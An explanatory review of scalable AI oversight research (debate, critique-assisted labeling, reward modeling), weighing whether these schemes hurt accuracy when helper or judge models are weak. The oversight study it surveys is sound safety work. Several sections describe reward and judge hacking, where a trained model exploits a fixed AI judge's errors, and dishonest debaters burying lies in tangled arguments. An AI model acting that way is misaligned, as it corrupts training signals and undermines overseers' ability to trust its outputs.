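# Which AI oversight schemes fail gracefully when the models are weak

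## What do these schemes assume, and what would it mean to fail gracefully?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably check the results themselves. Its best-known proposals all use AI models to help the person checking. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. In critique-assisted labeling, a model lists the flaws in an answer before a person grades it. Recursive reward modeling applies such assistance in layers, and market-style schemes reward a model for changing a forecast of what a person will conclude.

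All of these schemes assume models of a certain ability, and researchers mostly want to know whether the schemes will still work when models are far more capable than the people supervising them. But a developer may also adopt debate before models are good enough for it, or use it with a model that is weak in the subject being debated. Debate will still produce verdicts in these cases, but they may be only as good as an unaided person's, or worse.

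### Plain human feedback and where it runs out

In plain human feedback, a person judges an answer without help from a model, and the judgment becomes the training signal. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the original model towards outputs the reward model scores highly.

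How far this can go depends on what the person can judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how difficult they are for the human. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognize when they are done well, so a model can learn them from feedback but not by imitation. For still harder tasks, the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the behavior is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. For example, a novice who sees a single move by the Go program AlphaZero cannot tell whether it was good.

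People asked to grade such answers still do so, but they reward what looks right, and training then produces more of it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the human judge as fast becoming the weak link in oversight. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by software agents, and chose datasets on which both people and models make mistakes. A vote among three unaided people gave the right answer 62.5% of the time.

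Every scheme for improving on plain feedback has a judge and at least one helper. The judge gives the final verdict and is either a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for one. A helper is any model whose output the judge sees before deciding, such as a debater, critic, assistant or trader. Direct judgment is the same judge's verdict on the same item without a helper, and it is the baseline for plain feedback. When its models are below the level it assumes, a scheme fails gracefully if it does no worse than direct judgment and harmfully if it does worse.

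### What the four schemes require

In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For that to hold, the debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot expose, and training must bring both close to optimal play. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the known problem that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one has no short reply. The judge must also be above some threshold of competence. Irving and colleagues infer from complexity theory that a threshold exists, but they leave it to experiments to determine whether people are above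 it.

In critique-assisted labeling, a model writes down what is wrong with an answer, and a person uses that criticism to grade the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics also invented problems. For the scheme to work, the critic has to find real flaws that the person would have missed, without burying them in false ones, and the person has to be able to tell real flaws from invented ones once the critic points them out.

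Recursive reward modeling comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People train an assistant with their feedback, use it to help them judge a harder task, train another model on those judgments, and repeat the process with still harder tasks. The scheme assumes that people can judge the first tasks unaided, and that the assistants at each level make judgments at the next level more accurate.

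In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed market making, a scheme related to debate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how one model learns to predict what a person would conclude, and another produces, each turn, the argument that will change this prediction most. The scheme needs the first model to predict the person's judgment accurately, the second to find the considerations that matter, and the person's opinion to move towards the truth as they see more arguments.

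### Weak helper, weak judge, or both

"Weak models" can mean several things, each with a different danger. When the helper is weak and the judge is competent, the judge may follow the helper's wrong advice despite knowing better.

A weak judge with strong helpers has the information it needs but cannot use it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argue both sides of a question before AI judges of varying strength. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debates about an article that only the debaters could read. On questions where the debaters had no private information, it was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. The format may matter as much as the helpers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which the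 two models try to settle their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, while two stronger AI judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

When the helper and the judge are both weak, the helper has little to offer and the judge cannot recognize this. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs and made no measurable difference in two. In one of those two, the judge was a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the critic was less than one point better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

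The other unresponsive pair shows why a model's size or general skill is a poor guide to its usefulness as a critic. Its debater, gpt-oss-120B, solved 68% of the coding problems by itself, against 59% for the judge, gpt-oss-20B. Yet as a critic it was slightly worse at classifying answers than the judge was alone. A helper is weak or strong only relative to a particular judge on a particular kind of item. Elasky and colleagues found that this relative strength predicted where debate would help, while the judge's raw ability did not. With only five pairs, they present this as a hypothesis.

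### A single verdict and a training signal

In most of these experiments, the judge reads what the helpers wrote and gives a single verdict, and the researchers count how often the verdict is right. But the schemes are mainly meant for training, where the verdict on each answer becomes a reward that changes the model that wrote the answer. If the judge tends to accept confident but wrong solutions, the model will learn to write them.

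Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal while its real performance stalls or falls. It is called judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) produced judge hacking on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on the verdicts of a smaller AI judge that stayed fixed throughout. When the judge had no helper, the reward it gave kept rising, while the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell.

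In training, a scheme fails gracefully only if the resulting model is no worse than one trained on direct judgments. That baseline also changes, because direct judgments become less reliable as the model is optimized against them. A scheme that does slightly worse than direct judgment on single verdicts could still produce a better model if its errors are harder to exploit, and the reverse is just as possible.

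The kind of error a judge makes also matters. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time can therefore differ greatly in how well they train a model.

### Why beating consultancy is not enough

Many studies of debate compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the answer so that the consultant defends the right one exactly half the time. This split between honest and dishonest cases imitates a situation in which feedback does not distinguish the two.

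Consultancy is also a very low bar, because consultants argue for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant will be right 50% of the time. If a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 50% with a consultant and 60% after a debate, debate beats consultancy by ten points but still leaves the judge less accurate than judging alone. Kenton and colleagues found something close to this pattern in their 2024 experiments. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task they tested. On questions without a hidden article, AI judges weaker than the debaters got a small advantage or none from debate compared with judging directly, and the weakest lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline because of the even split.

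Assigned consultancy has another defect as a baseline for studying weak helpers. By design, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, however capable the model is, so a judge who always defers will score 50% with any model. The baseline therefore can't show how the accuracy of a deferring judge depends on the model's ability, which is what we want to measure.

Open consultancy removes this defect by letting the model choose the answer it defends. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The AI judges were about equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. Their accuracy therefore depended largely on the consultant's, and a less accurate consultant would have made them less accurate too.

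Whether a scheme fails gracefully depends on how it compares with direct judgment, but papers use similar names for different things. In Kenton and colleagues' "direct question-answering", the judge sees a question with two possible answers and has no helper, which is direct judgment. Elasky and colleagues use "Direct QA" to mean that a model solves the problem from scratch. Their nearest equivalent to direct judgment is a condition in which the judge sees a proposed answer and no further argument.

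It is also useful to compare a scheme with simply believing the helper. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban, and told them that their chatbot was usually but not always right. People were right 55% of the time when they judged directly and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better still by copying them. Imperfect deference to a good helper can therefore look like successful oversight, though the same deference does damage when the helper is bad.

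### Sandwiching

These comparisons need tasks on which someone knows the right answer and the judge does not. The standard way to arrange this is sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and that Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. The non-experts stand in for humanity once models know more than human experts do and there is no answer key to check them against.

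Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions from many fields, and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. Alone, they answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. When they could chat with an AI assistant, their scores rose to 75% and 77%, about ten points above the assistant's best results by itself.

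The design leaves a gap in the evidence about weak helpers, though, because it deliberately places the model above the non-experts, where the schemes' assumptions hold. Each task had five participants, one of whom did far better alone than the others (84% on one task and 89% on the other) and also beat the model. The reported results exclude both of these people because they violated the premise that participants lack something the model can supply. That was reasonable for sandwiching, but a study of graceful failure should include such people, because the helper was weak relative to them. Such a study has to put the model below the judge, either by weakening it or by choosing items on which it does badly.

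### The break-even rule

A little arithmetic shows what to expect there. Suppose a judge decides many cases. On a share *w* of them the judge adopts the helper's verdict, and on the rest the judge decides as if alone. Let *p* be the accuracy that the judge alone would have had on the adopted cases, *q* the helper's accuracy on those same cases, and *r* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Without the helper, total accuracy is *wp* + (1 − *w*)*r*. With the helper it is *wq* + (1 − *w*)*r*. The second term is the same in both, so the change in accuracy is

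*w*(*q* − *p*).

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and adopts the helper's verdict in half of all cases. A helper that is right 60% of the time changes the judge's accuracy by ½ × (60 − 70) = −5 points, lowering it to 65%. A helper that is right 90% of the time raises it by 10 points, to 80%. The table gives the judge's final accuracy for other degrees of reliance.

| Helper's accuracy (*q*) | Adopts 20% of verdicts | Adopts 50% | Adopts all |
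|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 74% | 80% | 90% |

At any level of reliance, the helper neither helps nor hurts when *q* equals *p*. Reliance affects only the size of the gain or loss, so the habit of trusting the helper, which is useful with a strong model, is what makes a weak one harmful.

Both accuracies refer to the adopted cases, so a judge who chooses well when to defer can benefit from a helper who is less accurate overall. For example, a judge who is right 90% of the time on half the questions and guesses on the other half might average 70%. If the judge consults a 60%-accurate helper only when they would otherwise guess, the average rises to 75%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar explains part of Bowman and colleagues' result. Reanalyzing the exam questions, they found that participants who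 exchanged more than one turn with the assistant were less likely to be right. This fits a strategy of answering what one knows and deferring on everything else.

Shi and colleagues' data show how much a judge could gain by choosing correctly between human and model answers. Unaided people were right and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always deferring to Sonnet would have raised accuracy by the difference, 2.8 points, to 65.3%. A judge who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78%.

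Real judges fall well short of that. The closest match to the worked example is an experiment with human raters by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, and selected the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. It rated 60.5% of these correctly, while unaided people managed about 70%. Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of its output. Those who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better on the sentences it had rated correctly (84% to 86%, against 71% unaided) and significantly worse on those it had rated incorrectly. Overall, the two effects roughly cancelled. The raters followed the checker more readily when it was right, so they avoided the loss of accuracy that trusting it indiscriminately would have caused.

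Search results and quoted evidence, given without reasoning or a verdict, were the only form of help that raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The simple formula doesn't account for this gain, because the raters had no verdict to adopt and instead reasoned better with more material. Adding the term (1 − *w*)*d* would account for it, where *d* is the change in the judge's own accuracy on the cases the judge still decides. *d* may also be negative, if a helper's presence makes the judge careless. In Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss pair, the AI judge worked through the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, although its measured accuracy happened not to change.

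Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who by then had practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence alone no longer helped, and raters shown the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, were now less accurate than unaided raters. The rule predicts this when *p* rises and *q* stays the same. The level a helper must reach therefore rises with the raters' unaided accuracy, so a helper can fall below it without getting worse.

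### Reliance and silence

So a scheme fails gracefully only if the judge relies less on the helper as the helper gets worse, or if the helper can stay silent when it has nothing reliable to offer. Otherwise *w* stays positive while *q* drops below *p*, and accuracy has to fall unless the helper's output improves the judge's own reasoning enough to compensate.

People rely less on a model when it is wrong, but not by enough. Recchia and colleagues' participants still moved towards the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, about half as far as when it was right, measured in log-odds. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people received either three candidate answers to choose from or a breakdown of the question with most parts already filled in. On items that the assisting model got wrong, human accuracy fell from about 36% without help to about 21% with either kind. On items that it got right,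 accuracy rose by 7 points with the candidate answers and by 11.5 with the breakdown. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the breakdown. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for all of the difference.

Those averages roughly suggest that if people kept the same habits with a worse model, the candidate answers would break even at a model accuracy of about 69%, slightly above what Sonnet achieved, and the breakdown at about 56%. With a model that is right half the time, people would lose about four points with the candidate answers and one and a half with the breakdown. So even when overall results hold steady with today's model, people may be relying on it in a way that would be harmful with a weaker one.

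A scheme can try to build in the adjustment. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities instead of plain verdicts, so that a judge who had learned nothing from a debate could report low confidence. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to admit ignorance, and wanted judges to reward the admission if the debater could justify it. Without that condition, a debater could always win by pleading ignorance, which would make debate useless. They wrote that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

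Withholding an AI's verdict when its confidence is low has worked at least once. Jain and colleagues used their fact-checker's verdict only where its confidence was above 62% and left the other sentences to unaided people. Accuracy over the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. This depended on a confidence score that tracked the checker's real accuracy fairly closely, which they got by running the checker 50 times on each sentence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing on a broader set of tasks. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better. The models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones only moderately well, with scores of 0.73 and 0.68 on a scale where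 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

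## Does a weak critic help or mislead the person who labels?

Critique-assisted labeling adds one step to plain human feedback. Before a person grades an answer, a critic model writes down what is wrong with it. The critic may be the same model that wrote the answer, given different instructions. The scheme relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A labeler might never notice that a program fails when its input is empty, but can check this in a minute after reading about it in a critique.

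People have to train the critic as well. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a critic to imitate critiques that labelers had written of a model's answers. Labelers then marked the critic's own critiques as helpful or not, and the model learned to predict those marks so that it could sort its critiques by how helpful a person would probably find them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used RLHF, with people's rankings of several critiques of the same answer as the feedback.

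The critic learns to write what labelers approve of. If labelers cannot tell a real flaw from one that only sounds plausible, training will reward the critic for reporting both, and the critic will share the weakness it was meant to correct.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that doesn't exist. Missing a flaw does no harm if the labeler reads the answer as carefully as they would have alone, because they can then give it the same grade as under plain feedback. But a labeler who takes the critic's silence as a sign that the answer is sound may miss a flaw they would otherwise have caught. The wrong answer then gets a high grade, and training reinforces it. The risk is greater when the critic has to state whether the answer is right, because it then endorses every answer whose flaws it misses.

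When a critic invents a flaw in a good answer, the labeler either believes it and lowers the grade or wastes time on it. Occasional random inventions only add noise to the labels. A critic that keeps raising the same false objection does more damage, because the answering model will learn to avoid whatever provokes it. McAleese and colleagues mention this as a reason catching more bugs might not lead to better models. Critics may remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent biases of their own.

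Weak critics often miss flaws because they follow the answer's own reasoning. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied critiques of mathematics solutions and found that models mostly repeated each step and then declared it correct. In one example, a solution contains the claim that two numbers must both be divisible by 4, which doesn't follow from the previous line. The small model Qwen2.5-7B restates the claim and approves it.

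The much larger Qwen2.5-72B showed the same tendency. Yang and colleagues asked it to critique solutions step by step, then either to critique each step again from a different angle or to find fault with its first critique. In solutions where the second critique judged every step correctly, the first had accepted 14% of the wrong steps and rejected 3% of the right ones. The true error rates were probably higher, since these figures leave out solutions that the model still misjudged the second time. A small model isn't necessarily a weak critic, though. After Yang and colleagues trained the 7B model on about 4,500 of the longer critiques and then with reinforcement learning, it was better at finding errors than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

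In the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases and objected to a right one in 1% to 11%. On logic puzzles they almost never invented flaws, perhaps because the worked examples in each puzzle would expose a false objection. Critics can more easily invent flaws in code. In one case the critic stepped through a correct program, left out a line that lowers a counter, and reported that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer, the model that had written the program, pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. Qwen3.5-35B, the critic in the weakest pairing, was the most prone to inventing flaws, which made up 45% of its errors.

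### Larger models wrote more helpful critiques

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained five models of differing ability to summarize some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. They asked labelers to list everything wrong with a summary. Some labelers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, each with its predicted helpfulness. The model had to criticize every summary, even a perfect one.

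Labelers with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave an average grade of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The lower grades might mean that labelers were seeing more real flaws or that the critiques had misled them into reporting false ones. To find out which, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without them.

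The people who wrote these misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from labelers with help and 73% from those without, so the proportion of false criticisms hardly changed. But labelers with help made more criticisms, so the number of false ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Since every one of these summaries was flawed, the test doesn't measure how often critiques led labelers to mark down a good one.

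The results on model size are encouraging for strong models but provide little evidence about the harm a weak one could do. Labelers rated larger models' critiques as helpful more often, even though each model was criticizing its own summaries and larger models left fewer flaws to find. Labelers could find no flaws in under 15% of the weakest model's summaries and over 30% of the strongest one's. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetizing, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it holds generally. Even their best model's critiques were helpful much less often than those written by people. They used only this model's critiques to assist labelers, so they didn't test whether a small model's critiques would have made the labels worse.

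Each model revised its summaries in response to its own critiques. When models could keep the original if they judged the revision to be worse, larger models improved their summaries and small ones barely changed theirs. When models had to submit the revision, the small ones did exceptionally badly. The option to keep the original limited the damage that poor critiques could do.

Two less prominent results bear more directly on label accuracy. Saunders and colleagues first had labelers choose the better of two answers, and used the combined judgment of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the model's critiques gave a small improvement that could have been chance. Critiques could therefore help labelers, but the model wasn't yet a good enough critic to show a clear benefit.

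In the other test, the model had to tell an honest summary from a misleading one without a person's help. It either predicted directly whether labelers would find fault with a summary, or wrote several critiques of the summary and used the highest predicted helpfulness among them. The critique method improved with more critiques but never did as well as direct prediction, possibly because the helpfulness score favored minor complaints over serious ones.

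### Catching more bugs means inventing more

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review Python code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, so that the people rating the critiques would know of at least one real flaw in each program. Each contractor described the bug and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program and scored whether they found the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial or made-up ones. Raters with no known bug to refer to often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

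Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. But models reported trivial and made-up problems much more often than people did, and CriticGPT's training reduced this without eliminating it.

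Critics that made more claims caught more bugs and invented more. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques for each program. They chose the one with the highest reward-model score after adding an adjustable bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which report more real bugs and more false ones. They don't know which setting produces the best labels, because finding out would require a separate round of labeling and training for each setting.

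A more capable critic starts with a better trade-off. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, but training specifically for critique also helped a lot. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching the gain from that training with a larger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

People can also filter out some of the problems a critic makes up. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments from it, and their reviews contained fewer made-up problems than the model's own and were about as thorough.

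Most of these results concern the quality of the critiques, and McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more problems leads to better labels. They tested this directly in one experiment, using competition programming problems that ChatGPT solved only after many attempts. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, each with a critique from an early GPT-4-sized critic, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The critic couldn't find the bugs in these solutions, and its critiques made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy. This is the closest either study comes to testing a weak critic that advises a human labeler on a task with a known answer.

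Bowman and colleagues gave people more freedom to test their error-prone assistant. Participants could question it however they liked until they had an answer they felt justified in trusting. For example, they could repeat a question several times to see whether the replies agreed, or point out a contradiction. Such questioning may partly explain why they outperformed the assistant, although Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests it wasn't the main reason. Each participant answered 100 questions with the same assistant, so the experiment can't show how unreliable an assistant must be before people do better without one.

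### Five AI judges with and without a critic

Elasky and colleagues measured whether the judge's verdicts become more accurate, which the earlier studies mostly did not. All the judges were AI models. The code task had 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to decide whether a solution was correct. The logic task used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the right output grid. In the full debate, the critic stated whether it agreed with the answer and why, and then the proposer and the critic gave further speeches. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement, which is critique-assisted labeling with an AI as the labeler.

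They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure that penalizes a judge for leaning towards one verdict. It starts from the F1 score, which combines two proportions for a given verdict, say "wrong". One is how many of the answers the judge called wrong really were wrong, and the other is how many of the wrong answers the judge caught. With *h* correct uses of the verdict, *f* incorrect uses and *m* missed cases, F1 is

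2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong".

Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts everything is 80% accurate, with an F1 of 0.89 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. A second judge who accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones is also 80% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of 0.69. The second judge is far more useful for training, because the first gives every answer the same reward.

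Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in the three pairings where it helped. The table instead compares how the judge performs with a single critique and how it performs when judging directly. The accuracies are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic's own verdicts | Judge with one critique | Change in macro-F1 |
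|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78% | 89% | 89% | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 76% | 91% | 91% | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63% | 78% | 80% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83% | 80% | 82% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 75% | 76% | 77% | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and the changes in the last two are not. The size of the first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer and work through an example before deciding. Simpler instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score by 8.5 points without a critique but did not raise its score with one, so the gain from the critique fell to about 10 points.

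The critiques also didn't always reduce the more damaging error, accepting a wrong answer. For the Qwen and Gemini pairings that benefited, most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. Without critiques, Opus 4.5 rejected many right answers to puzzles it could not solve, and the critiques mainly corrected this. They also made it accept wrong answers slightly more often, in 19% of all cases instead of 16%.

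### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited, and neither held in the other two.

The table shows the first condition. In the top three rows the critic is 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone, while in the last two it is slightly worse or barely better. Comparing how well a model checks answers with how well it produces them does not predict which critics help their judges. Every critic was better at checking than at solving, including the two that did not help.

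For the second condition, the model Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself, such as by tracing the program on a test input. In the three pairings that benefited, judges did this in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge largely stopped checking once there was a critic, and so did the small Qwen judge, whose rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These figures are rough because no person spot-checked the ratings.

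Two cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes, but it wrongly accepted totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge tried the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, made up a new input and found that the program failed. In the second case, the critic told the gpt-oss judge that a program gave the wrong output for input 0. The program had no special rule for 0, but the judge wrote out a table of checks that included one and approved the program with 99% confidence.

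There is reason to doubt, however, that the second condition protects a judge from a bad critic. In the top three rows of the table, the judge with a critique is almost exactly as accurate as the critic, but judges who tested each claim and threw out the false ones should have done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds results on mathematics problems, reports the judges' recall, which is roughly the share of cases they got right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which checked its work in nearly every correct verdict, had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56.

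Some of this drop must come from the problems themselves, since those that fool the critic are likely to be hard for the judge too. But the post's interpretation is that judges probably just accept the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to verify. A judge can write out a derivation that only retraces the critic's argument, and a reviewer reading the transcript would count this as checking. In all five pairings, the critic and judge also came from the same model family or developer, so they may share blind spots.

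If judges mostly adopt the critic's verdict, that would explain why one critique produced almost all of the gain. The critic's first statement already contains its verdict and its best reason, and neither side could change position afterwards. In the three pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. Only the small Qwen judge changed many of its verdicts. The extra speeches turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 of its acceptances into rejections, out of 988 verdicts, but its error rate barely changed.

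### Does the judge have to be above a threshold?

According to the paper, the judge's raw ability does not predict the split. But the forum post, which Elasky and colleagues rewrote in June 2026, says that debate helps when the judge "is above a capabilities threshold".

In the paper, a judge's raw ability is how often it solves the problems itself. These rates aren't comparable between the logic puzzles and the programming problems, because the puzzles are much harder. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 solved only 13% and 29% of the puzzles and still benefited from a critic, while the two code judges that didn't benefit solved 52% and 59% of the programming problems. Among the three code judges, the one that benefited was also the best solver, at 65%. A threshold that varies by subject, which the post allows, fits the results about as well as the paper's explanation.

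In one experiment, Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge, giving the Qwen code answers and critiques to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them, instead of Qwen3.5-35B. Without a critique, the stronger judge's macro-F1 was 80, compared with 66 for the weaker judge. With a critique, both scored about 85, so the benefit fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. This supports the paper's view that the gap between critic and judge matters, but it doesn't rule out a minimum ability that judges need to benefit from critiques, because the original judge was already good enough to benefit. Testing for a minimum would require pairing a strong critic with a series of weaker and weaker judges. Gemma 7B's failure to benefit in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates suggests that there is one.

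The two accounts are compatible if a judge has to be strong enough to follow a critique but weaker than the critic. The new mathematics results complicate this less than they appear to. The post counts five successes in eight combinations of models and subjects, including gpt-oss on mathematics, although the same pairing failed on code. The mathematics result is a success only in comparison with consultancy. The gpt-oss judge scored 68 after hearing the proposer defend its answer, 75 after a full debate, and 75 when it saw the answer alone. On mathematics, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower after a one-sided defense than with direct judgment, which made debate look good by comparison.

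Debate improved on direct judgment in four of the eight combinations of judge and subject, but it did not help gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B in either subject. These are also the two smallest judges, so these results can't separate the effect of a weak judge from the effect of a critic with no advantage over the judge.

### Are the null results graceful failures?

Neither pairing in the last two rows of the table did measurably worse with a critique than by direct judgment, so both appear to fail gracefully. But the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 0.8 for gpt-oss, and from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 5.7 for the small Qwen pairing.

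A more serious problem is that these pairings hardly test the question. By the break-even rule, a judge that blindly follows a critic of about its own accuracy will score about the same as one that ignores it. Telling these two behaviors apart requires a critic that is clearly worse than the judge, and none of the five was. The nearest case is gpt-oss, where the critic was 3.5 points less accurate than the judge alone, and the judge lost 1.3 points of accuracy with the critique. The share of all cases in which the judge accepted a wrong answer rose from 13.0% to 14.9%. These changes are small enough to be chance but are in the direction the rule predicts. Since both judges checked their work less when a critic was present, they would probably have done noticeably worse with a poorer one.

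The mathematics results contain two more possible losses. The gpt-oss judge scored 75 alone and 73 with one critique. The small Qwen judge scored 62.5 both alone and with one critique, but 57.5 after a full debate. Elasky and colleagues give no significance test for either comparison. On code, where they had somewhat more problems, they calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 3 to 5 points, so the 2-point loss is well within the noise and the 5-point loss is borderline. If the 5-point loss is real, the later speeches caused it, since one critique left the score unchanged.

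Elasky and Nakasako had seen what looked like a much larger failure in February 2026 experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks. The AI judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% without one. They traced the difference mainly to the benchmark. Its tests often contradicted the written instructions, so a judge could approve a program that followed the instructions and still be marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed all 1,140 tasks and found problems with 57% of them. The result is only limited evidence about weak critics, but it shows that faulty tests can make a helper look harmful.

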